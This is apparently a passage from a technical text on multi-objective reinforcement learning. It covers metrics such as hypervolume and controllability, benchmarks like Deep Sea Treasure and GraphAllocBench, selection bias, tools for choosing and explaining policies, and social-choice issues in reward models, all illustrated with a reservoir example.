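The conclusion is right, but the two percentages are weak support for it. The dam's scores were negative, so expected utility has no natural zero. Adding 20 to every score wouldn't change any decision, but it would turn a near-doubling into a much smaller percentage increase. The percentage for hypervolume also depends on the choice of reference point. The reservoir example is stronger evidence, because a different set scores better on each metric. Maximal utility loss avoids the problem because it is a difference between two utilities, so a constant added to every score cancels out.

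### Policies that ignore the weights

All these metrics score a collection of results without checking which input produced which result. Suppose a preference-conditioned policy has learned A, B and C but applies the weights backwards, so a council that enters 0.9 for water gets the policy meant for 0.1. Its hypervolume is still 30. Its expected utility is still 5.525, because that formula assumes every council gets the policy in the set that suits it best. The councils would actually average 3.575, less than the 5 they would average if the reservoir always followed A.

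De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard metrics can detect such failures. They define *controllability* as the degree to which changes in the weights produce the desired changes in behaviour. They trained three kinds of agent on three games: MOBA, a battle between two teams of five; Snake, with 256 snakes in a shared grid; and Tetris. The first kind used PPO, a common learning algorithm, with the game's usual single reward. The second used a multi-objective version that takes the weights as an input. The third used the same multi-objective version without that input, so only the second could respond to the weights.

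For each algorithm and game, the researchers trained 30 agents with different random seeds and kept the best, judged by game performance and equally weighted return. They tested those agents with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. The table compares ordinary PPO, which ignores the weights, with the agent that receives them.

| Game | Hypervolume, PPO | Hypervolume, with weights | Expected utility, PPO | Expected utility, with weights |
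|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.68 | 5.82 |

PPO had the higher hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games. Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the weight vector with that of the results, was 0.783 for both agents in Snake and only slightly higher for the controllable agent in the other two games. Sparsity distinguished the agents in every game, but it penalized the controllable agent for the wider spread of its results.

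In the MOBA experiment, the researchers rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 below the worst result, so the largest possible hypervolume is 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO reached 1.330, which means it was almost the best on all three objectives at once. Nearly every user would have been better off with it, whatever weights they chose. PPO's higher hypervolume did reflect better play, but a high hypervolume is not evidence that users can steer the agent.

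### Measuring control with rank correlation

To measure control, de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose Spearman's rank correlation for each objective. One ranks the 30 tests by the weight on an objective, ranks them again by the result on that objective, and calculates

ρ = cov(R_w, R_v) / (σ(R_w) σ(R_v))

where R_w and R_v are the two lists of ranks. A value of 1 means that more weight always brought a better result, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that more weight always brought a worse one. These are the results for the agent that receives the weights:

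| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Avoiding death | 0.520 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.737 |
| MOBA | Destroying towers | 0.056 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.160 |
| Snake | Eating dead snakes' remains | −0.655 |
| Snake | Avoiding death | 0.959 |
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.874 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.695 |

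All the results except those for towers and food are statistically significant. The Tetris agent also responded to a change of weights during a game. When the researchers moved all the weight to rotation halfway through, after a short delay it rotated pieces much more often.

In Snake, putting more weight on eating remains led the agent to earn less from them. The trade-off between objectives can't explain this, because an agent that maximises the weighted sum never does worse on an objective when that objective's weight rises and the other weights keep the same ratio to one another. The researchers suspect the design of the rewards. Eating food gives a reward of 0.1, eating remains only 0.01, and dying −1. With 80% of the weight on remains and 10% on food, food is still worth more (0.010 against 0.008), so the weighted reward gave little incentive to pursue remains. In a flood-control system,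 the same problem could lead to more floods when a council raises the weight on flood safety.

The correlation can be below 1 even for a policy that follows its weights perfectly. With 30 evenly spaced weights on water, a reservoir that always used the correct policy would use only A, B and C, and the resulting ties would lower its correlation to 0.87. With three or more objectives, the other weights also change from test to test and disturb the ranking. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the response, so a policy whose water supply rose only from 4.000 to 4.001 could score 1. The correlation is undefined for an agent whose results never change.

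The researchers reported only their best training runs, so the experiment also doesn't show how much controllability varies between runs. An engineer who trains a single agent may get one that is much harder to steer than those reported.

A simple addition would be to measure the average utility that users actually receive, by running the policy with each set of weights and scoring the result with those same weights. This would expose the backwards reservoir policy, which would score 3.575 instead of 5.525. Together with the correlation for each objective, this measure would show how well the policy serves its users and which weights have no effect.

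### A benchmark that measures obedience

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) include a similar measure in *GraphAllocBench*, a set of 19 problems about running a city. At each step, the agent can add or remove one unit of production for a need such as a food bank, which uses up or frees resources such as labour and water. To calculate the *ordering score*, they vary the weight on one objective at a time, compute the rank correlation between the weight and the result, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and average it over all objectives. A score of 0.5 means no relationship on average.

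The three largest problems have 100 needs, 100 resources and five objectives. On one of them, a network designed for graphs reached a hypervolume of 33.7 million, more than four times the 7.9 million of an ordinary network. But it hardly followed the weights, with an ordering score of 0.54 (an average correlation of 0.08), compared with 0.82 (an average correlation of 0.64) for the ordinary network. The average could also combine objectives that respond well with others that move the wrong way, as in Snake, so the separate correlations are more informative.

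The benchmark also reports the share of an agent's results that none of its other results dominate. On one problem, two methods had almost the same hypervolume, 0.92 and 0.90 of the ideal, but 27% of the first method's results were undominated, compared with 86% of the second's. The lower this share, the more likely a user is to get a wasteful policy. The share can be misleading on its own, because an agent that always gives the same result scores 100%. On one of the hardest problems, the two methods with the highest shares of undominated results had the lowest hypervolumes.

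Jiang and colleagues trained each method only five times, and warn that individual comparisons show trends rather than a settled ranking.

### Why estimated values mislead the person choosing

All the metrics so far take the value vectors as given. A planning algorithm with a complete model can often calculate them exactly, but a learning algorithm only estimates them. Hayes and colleagues point out that users may then overlook the best policy because its estimate is too low, and that the policy they choose may perform worse than estimated.

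Choosing the highest estimate makes disappointment likely even when the errors are random. Suppose 50 policies all have a true utility of 4.8, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will average about 5.9, but the chosen policy will still deliver 4.8. Q-learning has a similar problem during training. At each step it uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high, and passes the error back to earlier states. Neural networks can add further errors.

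Errors can also make the program delete good policies. For example, if a policy with true scores of (5.5, 2.5) gets an estimate of (6.2, 3.1), it seems to dominate B, so the program deletes B and shows the council the worse policy.

Hayes and colleagues recommend testing the policies separately before anyone chooses one. These tests correct the displayed scores but do not restore B, so the engineer should also keep and test policies just below the estimated front. The tests need new simulated runs, because the runs that made a policy look good are biased in its favour. Where nobody can simulate or try out a policy, as in much of medicine, off-policy evaluation has to replace these tests.

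The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference matters. If yearly flood safety has a standard deviation of 3, the difference of 1.6 between A and D is twice its standard error after about 28 simulated years per policy. For a difference of 0.1, the engineer needs about 7,200 years per policy to reach the same ratio. Simulating the same rainfall for both policies can reduce these numbers. Rare disasters need separate attention, because a flood that happens once in a thousand years has a 90% chance of not occurring in 100 simulated years.

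The same selection effect can bias published comparisons of algorithms. For one robot task, Felten and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times but plotted the front from the run with the highest expected utility. Such a plot shows what the algorithm can achieve with luck, so an engineer who can do only one training run should expect a worse result.

### Deep Sea Treasure and its successors

Researchers still often test new methods on Deep Sea Treasure, which *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) calls a standard, widely used benchmark. In this game, a submarine trades travel time for treasure. The exact front is known, which makes the game useful for finding programming errors, but it is very small. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) count 60 positions and four actions, so a table with about 240 entries can hold everything a program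 needs to learn. They also prove that hitting a wall or running out of time is always a waste, which makes the search even easier. Nothing in the game is random, so a deterministic policy gets the same result in every run, and the game can't show whether a method confuses SER with ESR.

Results from different papers may not even be for the same problem. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists two sets of treasure values. The original values rise from 1 to 124, with the largest jumps at the end, so most of the treasures resemble policy D. The other set rises from 0.7 to 23.7, with the largest jump at the start, so the front is convex and weighted sums can also find the middle treasures. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* describes values that grow exponentially with distance and calls the resulting front strictly convex, but weighted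 sums cannot find the middle treasures when values grow exponentially. Papers that use this benchmark should list their treasure values.

Cassimon and colleagues designed a harder version with a third objective, saving fuel. The submarine now accelerates in two directions, which gives up to 355,740 combinations of state and action. Fuel use is measured as the sum of the squared accelerations, but a collision stops the submarine without using any fuel. The researchers note that a program could therefore learn to brake by hitting the wall, so a good score in this game is not evidence of safe steering.

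For a wider range of tests, researchers can use MO-Gymnasium, an open-source library whose environments return a reward vector instead of a single number. Felten and colleagues introduced it with more than 20 environments, and also introduced MORL-Baselines, which contains more than ten algorithms. Each environment has a version number that changes whenever a modification might affect the results. Before MO-Gymnasium, many researchers published code and then stopped maintaining it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) links the scarcity of comparisons between algorithms to the lack of standard software.

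Common software makes algorithms easier to compare, but it doesn't settle which is best. On a simulated running robot, two related algorithms, GPI-LS and GPI-PD, led on hypervolume and expected utility, while PGMORL and CAPQL led on sparsity. Felten and colleagues write that the field has not agreed on which metrics to prefer in which situation. They also gave the algorithms very different amounts of training, from 100,000 steps for GPI-PD to 5 million for PGMORL, because some need few steps but a lot of computing time. On a hopping robot, PGMORL looked much better when they measured training in minutes instead of steps, although the GPI algorithms still led. They did not tune the settings exhaustively, and they describe the experiments as a proof of concept.

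Computing time limits what researchers can test. Felten and colleagues needed about three months of computing for all their runs. With PufferMO, a faster toolkit by De las Heras Molins and colleagues, training runs of 150 million to 3 billion steps took about 3 to 17 minutes. *MO-Playground* (2026) speeds up robot simulations by running them on graphics processors. Faster tools make it practical to train 30 agents instead of five, and so to report how much the results vary.

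For problems in which several agents each have several objectives, *MOMAland* (2024) provides a separate set of environments.

The available benchmarks still leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues asked for tests with many objectives, several agents, long time horizons and partly observable states. GraphAllocBench meets part of this request, with up to five objectives in its main problems, but Jiang and colleagues leave uncertainty in the environment to future work. An algorithm that ranks well on robots and games may also not rank well in other fields. For example, GPI-LS did worse than evolutionary search on a simulation of the Nile. An engineer should therefore repeat the comparison on a model of the actual system.

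### Tests in unfamiliar surroundings

A policy may also score well only because the test environment matches the training environment. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, changed the environment after every training episode, for example by making the floor more slippery. They then tested eight algorithms on a range of configurations. For each configuration, they compared the agent's hypervolume with that of the best known front, usually one assembled from specialists trained only in that configuration. A score of 1 would mean that the general agent matched the specialists.

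| Environment | Best score |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Running robot | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

Scores were close to zero on a Super Mario stage left out of training, even though it looks similar to stages the agents had practised. Teoh and colleagues infer that the agents had memorised sequences for particular stages. In the lava grid, a specialist took the best routes while the general agent wandered at random.

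The scores probably make some of the failures look worse than they are, because the reference point consists of the worst values on the best known front. For the reservoir, this point is (4, 0). A and C both have a hypervolume of zero, so an agent that found only A and C would score 0, although its expected utility is 5.5 out of a possible 5.525. An agent that found only B would score 0.81 with an expected utility of 4.5. The effect is smaller on fronts with many policies, and the paper also defines a version of the score based on expected utility. Still, an agent that scores near zero may have found policies that are useful to someone.

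The same experiments also support keeping objectives separate. The hopping robot's usual reward combines forward speed, effort and a bonus for not falling. In six test configurations, several multi-objective agents earned more of this combined reward than an agent trained only on that reward. On a normal floor, the best weights favoured speed, and the robot leaned forward. On a slippery floor, the best weights placed more emphasis on keeping the body high, and the robot stayed upright. The single-objective agent had learned only one way of moving, and it failed in difficult conditions.

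However, Teoh and colleagues picked the best multi-objective result for each configuration after seeing the scores. They gave the single-objective agent the same number of attempts, but all its attempts used the same policy. The comparison shows that the set contained a suitable behaviour for each floor. A robot stepping onto ice for the first time would still need a way to find out which weights to use before it falls.

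## Choosing a policy and keeping it suitable in use

A high-scoring set of policies is of little use if nobody can choose from it. For the Nile, evolutionary search returned 327 policies with four scores each. A council would find these harder to compare than the four policies for its reservoir.

### Narrowing the choice

With two objectives, a scatter plot shows where a small loss on one objective brings a large gain on the other. With more objectives, engineers often use a parallel-coordinates plot, in which each objective is a vertical axis and each policy is a line that crosses all the axes. Users can set a minimum on any axis and hide the lines that fall below it. They can also group the remaining policies by similar scores and compare only the policies in a chosen group.

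Policies with similar scores can behave differently. Two reservoir policies might both score (5, 4.4) for water supply and flood safety, one by releasing a little water every day and the other by releasing a lot on a few nights. The large releases could sweep an angler off the bank, but neither objective measures that risk.

In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) present a method for finding such pairs:

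1. Run each policy 50 times and record its states and actions.
2. Use a neural network to condense each recording into three numbers, so that similar behaviour gets similar numbers.
3. Average these numbers over each policy's runs.
4. Flag neighbouring policies on the front whose behaviour differs much more than their scores do.

They also calculate two measures for the whole set, using each policy's two nearest neighbours. Continuity is low when neighbours on the front behave differently. Trustworthiness is low when policies that behave alike are far apart on the front. Both are 1 if every policy has the same nearest neighbours on the front as in behaviour.

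| Simulation | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine with treasure to its left and right | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine with treasure along a smooth curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Running robot, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopping robot, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

There can be exceptions even when the values are high. One policy for the hopping robot lunged forward with large movements, while a neighbouring policy stayed upright and made smaller ones. But the researchers could hardly see a difference between two flagged policies for the running robot. A flag is therefore a reason to watch both policies, not evidence that one is worse. The method may also miss some differences because it averages over runs. For example, if a submarine went left in half its runs and right in the others, its averages would fall somewhere in between.

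Video summaries make policies quicker to watch. Mone and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues that uses a policy's learned values to find important moments, turns those moments into short highlights, and groups policies by both behaviour and scores. The method works only for policies whose learned values are accessible.

### Which experience produced a trade-off

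A council may also want to know why a policy makes a particular trade-off. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) answer this by removing parts of the policy's experience. For each set of weights, they record 25 runs of a trained policy, cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, and sort the pieces into clusters of similar behaviour. They train one copy of the policy on all the pieces and further copies with a different cluster left out each time. If a copy becomes faster but uses more energy, the missing cluster probably helped to save energy.

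The table shows their results for a running robot with equal weights on speed and saving energy. Higher is better.

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In the videos, cluster 0 contained small, slow hops, and clusters 1 and 2 contained longer, faster strides. This explains the results for clusters 0 and 2, but not why the robot got faster without cluster 1. (One passage in the paper has the effect of cluster 0 the wrong way round.)

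To rank clusters by their influence on the trade-off, Rajapakse and colleagues use the score

|w₁Δ₁ − w₂Δ₂|

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the relative losses on each objective when the cluster is missing. The published scores for the running robot leave out the weights, while those for two other robots include them, so they are not comparable. Cluster 0 has a score of 0.488 but would have 0.244 with the weights. The score can also be high when there is no trade-off. For a four-legged robot, the top score of 0.418 went to a cluster whose removal reduced one objective by 15% and the other by 61%.

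The copies also differ from the original policy. The running robot's copy was 10% slower than the original even with all the data, and a swimming robot's copy covered 23% less distance. Explanations based on small differences between copies may therefore not apply to the original.

Removing one recording at a time can miss how recordings work together. If two recordings show the same useful manoeuvre, removing only one changes nothing, so both seem worthless. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, instead estimate how well a policy would do with many random subsets of the recordings. They fit a model in which subsets that differ by fewer recordings have more similar effects on performance. The model can then predict the effect of removing both recordings.

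They also used the method to choose which tasks to include in training. They report 50% better agreement with the true effects, which matches the average gain over one of three older methods. Over the best older method on each of the same two benchmarks, the gains were 11% and 13%. The method is useful for an engineer selecting training data, but a council would still need somebody to turn the influence scores into an explanation.

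### Whether these aids help people

There is little evidence that such aids lead to better choices. Rajapakse and colleagues tested TREX only on simulated robots, and Mone and colleagues judged the videos themselves. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study in which 20 people read summaries of how several agents coordinate their tasks. They answered questions more accurately with the paper's new summaries than with a simpler kind, and rated the new ones slightly more complete. But the participants didn't have to choose between trade-offs, and someone who understands the policies perfectly may still pick one that doesn't suit them.

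### When several people have to agree

So far, the council has had a single utility function. Suppose instead that it represents farmers, who put a weight of 0.8 on water, and a town, which puts 0.2 on it. Each group values a policy by its weighted sum.

| Policy | Farmers | Town | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 6) | 4.40 | 5.60 | 5.00 | 4.40 |
| B (6, 3) | 5.40 | 3.60 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
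| C (7, 0) | 5.60 | 1.40 | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| D (5, 4.4) | 4.88 | 4.52 | 4.70 | 4.52 |

Averaging the two utilities selects A, and protecting the worse-off group selects D. Both methods assume that a point of utility means the same to farmers as to the town. If the farmers used a scale ten times as large, averaging would select B, and protecting the worse-off group would select A. Someone must also decide whether to count each group once or each person once.

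In a negotiation, the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. John Nash's bargaining solution chooses the policy with the highest product of the two groups' gains over that fallback. If a court would impose a rule worth 4 to the farmers and 3 to the town, the products are 1.04 for A, 0.84 for B and 1.34 for D, so they agree on D. The town would reject C. If old water rights raised the farmers' fallback to 4.6, the farmers would reject A, and B would beat D by 0.48 to 0.43. Changing one group's scale doesn't affect the choice, which is an advantage over the other two methods. But a group with a strong legal position gets more of what it wants, regardless of need.

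The groups could also agree to use A and B in alternate years. The farmers would average 4.9 and the town 4.6, so both would do better than under D, but the town would have to accept weaker protection in the years that use B.

### What a shared reward model does with disagreement

Developers of language models often combine many people's preferences by fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons, without explicitly choosing any of these methods. According to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), this ranks answers in the same order as a *Borda count*, in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. The result applies when the reward model can give any answer any score.

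Suppose three members of a council rank the reservoir policies C, B, D, A from best to worst, and two rank them B, A, D, C. These rankings fit weights on water of 0.8 and 0.61 respectively. C gets 9 points, B 12, D 5 and A 4, so B wins although three of the five members prefer C to B. That may be a good result, since C is the last choice of the other two. But if the council drops A and D, C beats B by 3 points to 2. The winner can therefore depend on which other answers a developer includes in the comparisons.

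Real reward models can't give every answer an arbitrary score, which creates another problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score each answer with a weighted sum of its features. It proves that standard training can produce a model that ranks one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The model can also fail to reproduce a ranking that a majority of raters supports on every pair of answers.

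Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this can happen with a single rater if the model's weights are limited in size. In numbers that fit their example, the rater values an answer at its second feature plus 0.5 times its first.

| Answer | Features | Rater's value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
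| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers c to b, but the model ranks b higher. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature. The model reduces its total error most by putting nearly all its limited weight on that feature, even though it then gets the small difference between b and c wrong. Disagreement among several raters has a similar effect even without an explicit limit on the weight, because a large score difference produces a large error when some raters prefer the lower-scored answer.

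Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with suitably limited parameters. Changing the data can help. In the idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all differences are equally large, a linear model respects unanimous preferences, but it can still override majorities.

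Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule, which favours answers that win the most majority votes against other answers. It considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the drawbacks of imposing such requirements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes another option, Nash learning, which trains the language model on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to one score. Its solution can be a random mixture of answers. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by equal margins, the model gives each answer a third of the time. Choosing at random may be acceptable for the wording of a poem but not for advice about an overdose.

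These proofs show that a unanimous preference can lose, but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that large groups of raters seldom agree completely, and they consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model might then score an answer higher even though it is worse on all three. Developers can look for this error by testing the model on pairs of answers where every principle favours the same one.

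### Several agents on one river

The farmers and the town had to agree on one policy, but when each party controls its own dam, nobody can choose a policy for everyone. In 2020, Rădulescu and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of these multi-agent problems based on whether the agents share a reward vector and whose utility function applies.

| Rewards | Utility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | One for the team | One company runs two dams |
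| Shared | One for each agent | Two operators get the same scores but value them differently |
| Separate | One for each agent | Each country on a river cares about its own water and power |
| Shared or separate | A function set for the whole group | A regulator weighs the operators' interests |

A team that shares one utility function can look for the best joint policy, but agents with different utility functions need a stable outcome, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Hayes and colleagues note that the form of the utility functions can determine whether a stable outcome exists.

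Here is a small invented example. Each of two operators chooses either water, which adds (2, 0) to a shared total, or flood safety, which adds (0, 2). The first operator cares only about the higher of the two scores and the second only about the lower. Under SER, where each applies its utility to the average result, no stable outcome exists:

- If both choose water, the total is (4, 0), so the second operator switches to flood safety.
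- The total is then (2, 2), so the first operator also switches, which raises the higher score from 2 to 4.
- The total is now (0, 4), so the second operator switches back to water, and the first soon follows.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If both operators toss a coin, the average is (2, 2). The first operator can then get an average of (3, 1), worth 3 instead of 2, by always choosing water.

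Under ESR, each operator applies its utility to every run, and choosing by coin toss is stable because neither operator can gain by choosing differently. The first gets 4 when their choices match and 2 otherwise, so it averages 3 whatever it does. The second gets 0 or 2 and averages 1 whatever it does. Because every outcome has a single value for each operator, Nash's theorem guarantees a stable outcome in any game with finitely many players and choices. Operators who apply their utility to average outcomes may instead need a binding agreement.

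Researchers can test algorithms for multi-agent problems with several objectives in the MOMAland environments, which Felten (2024) describes in the doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis covers two ways of solving these problems. Decomposition uses different sets of weights to turn the reward vectors into single rewards, then applies ordinary multi-agent algorithms. Centralisation treats the whole group as one agent that chooses everybody's actions, which quickly becomes impractical as the group grows, since even ten dams with three gate settings each have 59,049 joint actions.

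### Switching to another trade-off

Once a policy is in use, the council can switch to another one, or enter new weights, without retraining. But the new policy may not match its published results at first, because those are averages from the usual starting conditions. If the council switches from C to A in November, when C has filled the lake, A starts with much less room for storm water than usual. Before switching, an engineer should simulate the new policy from the current water level. A policy that keeps track of earlier rewards also has to keep receiving rewards while in use, as Vamplew and Foale warn.

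Switching is harder when the council wants a kind of utility function that nobody trained for. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) trains one fixed-size network on a sequence of changing utility functions. The method rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1, divides the possible results into a grid, and calculates the average utility in each cell. If the council's utility is the lower of two scores, the averages in a four-cell grid are 0.17, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.67. The method uses these averages to strengthen or weaken the network's connections, so similar utility functions use similar parts of the network.

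With ten divisions for each objective, the grid has 100 cells for two objectives and 100,000 for five. A coarser grid can hide a firm limit, because a cell's average utility can be the same whether utility drops suddenly or declines gradually within it. Deschamps and colleagues use ESR because good results under an earlier utility function shouldn't make up for bad ones under the present one. Someone must also tell the program when preferences have changed and what the new utility function is.

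### Adding an objective discovered too late

Suppose the council learns after a year that sudden releases endanger people on the banks. An engineer can first simulate all the existing policies again and score them on bank safety as well. This should include policies the original search discarded, because a policy with scores of (4.8, 4), which was worse than D on both original objectives, belongs on the new front if it is much safer for people on the banks. If none of the old policies is safe enough, the engineer has to train new ones.

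Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, present a way to reuse earlier training. Their method, MAPEX, starts with one specialist policy for each objective, so the council would need a new specialist only for bank safety. It then creates policies in between:

1. Find a gap on the front and choose weights that point to its middle.
2. Draw recorded actions from each specialist's training data in proportion to these weights.
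3. Estimate how much better or worse each action is than the new policy's own choice on every objective, and combine these differences with the weights to get a number A.
4. Train the new policy to imitate the recorded actions, with an importance of exp(A/β) for each action up to a fixed maximum.

With β = 1, an action with A = 0.5 counts about twice as much as one with A = −0.28. On five simulated robot tasks, MAPEX produced fronts comparable to those of established methods while using far less new experience. The abstract gives the amount as 0.001% of theirs, but the introduction's figure of up to 1,000 times less corresponds to 0.1%. MAPEX also needs the specialists' training data and models that estimate values for each objective. If the dam's records contain only monthly totals, they can't show which releases were dangerously sudden.

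A program may also lose access to an earlier reward, for example because a sensor fails. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal*, designed CORe3 for this problem. Its network has a shared part and a separate output for each objective, so it can add an output when a new objective arrives. While a reward is available, a second model learns to predict it. When the reward disappears, the program trains on the predictions instead, which keeps it from forgetting the old objective.

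If no prediction is wrong by more than δ, the resulting policy's weighted total is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 2 points out of 100. But δ is the largest error in any situation, including those the program hasn't seen. A new objective may lead the policy into these unseen situations, where nobody can check the predictions if the sensor no longer works.

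Li, Chen and colleagues report that CORe3 beat the best alternative by 171% on hypervolume in their tests, but the gain varied widely. On a task called FTN, CORe3 scored 1.06 and the best alternative scored 1.04. More importantly for safety, CORe3 kept its performance on earlier objectives in FTN, while ordinary further training reduced it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also describes CORe3 as able to add objectives without losing earlier ones. CORe3 assumes a weighted sum of objectives, so it can't look for policies like D.

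When objectives come and go constantly, even brief retraining may take too long. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) gives the example of a robot that feeds cats in a shelter, where each hungry cat is a new objective. Each objective gets its own copy of a policy. The copies bid for control, and the highest bidder chooses the robot's actions for a fixed number of steps. High bids carry a penalty, which discourages exaggerated bids. When a cat has eaten, the program removes that cat's copy. The auction also lets people see which objective the robot is pursuing.

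For a dam, the rules of the auction would affect how often flood safety wins control. Suppose control is worth 5 to flood safety, 3 to irrigation and 1 to power. If only the winner is penalized for its bid, flood safety wins in any stable outcome without random bids, provided the highest permitted bid is large enough and the penalty per unit of bidding is below 2. If every bidder is penalized, stable bidding is random, and flood safety wins only 70% of the time. An auction can also fail to count the combined gain of several objectives. If one objective would gain 5 from turning right and two others would each gain 3 from turning left, the robot turns right, although turning left would give a total gain of 6. The method works best when all the objectives are of the same kind, such as reaching different cats, so bank safety would need its own training.

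### Use outside simulators

Most of the methods above have run only in simulators or on past records. These are the main exceptions and one system close to use:

| System | Use outside simulation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | Flights with real drones | Felten presents them as evidence that the approach is viable |
| Small robot with priorities that depend on its surroundings | Indoor test | It did well with the full method |
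| ACAS Xa, for airliners | None in service as of June 2026 | Results come from simulations and replayed encounters |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Public since January 2025 | Many people use it, but with one trade-off fixed in training |

Felten's agents learned to fly Crazyflie drones in formation while pursuing different objectives. Crazyflies stay in the air for only a few minutes per charge, so these flights can show that a policy still works on real hardware, but not that it would keep working for many years, as a reservoir policy must through droughts, silt and broken gates. DeepSeek-R1 has had by far the most use, but its users can't choose another point on the Pareto front, so its popularity is not evidence that people can pick a suitable trade-off.

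There is not yet evidence from any of these four systems that people can choose a policy from a set, use it for years and get the results they expected on every objective. Collecting such evidence for a reservoir would take a long time. If yearly flood safety has a standard deviation of 3, the average of nine years has a standard error of 1. A council that chose A for its flood safety of 6 could then be fairly sure something was wrong only if the measured average was below about 4. It would notice a problem sooner by also checking each month whether inflows, water levels and releases stay within the simulator's predicted ranges.
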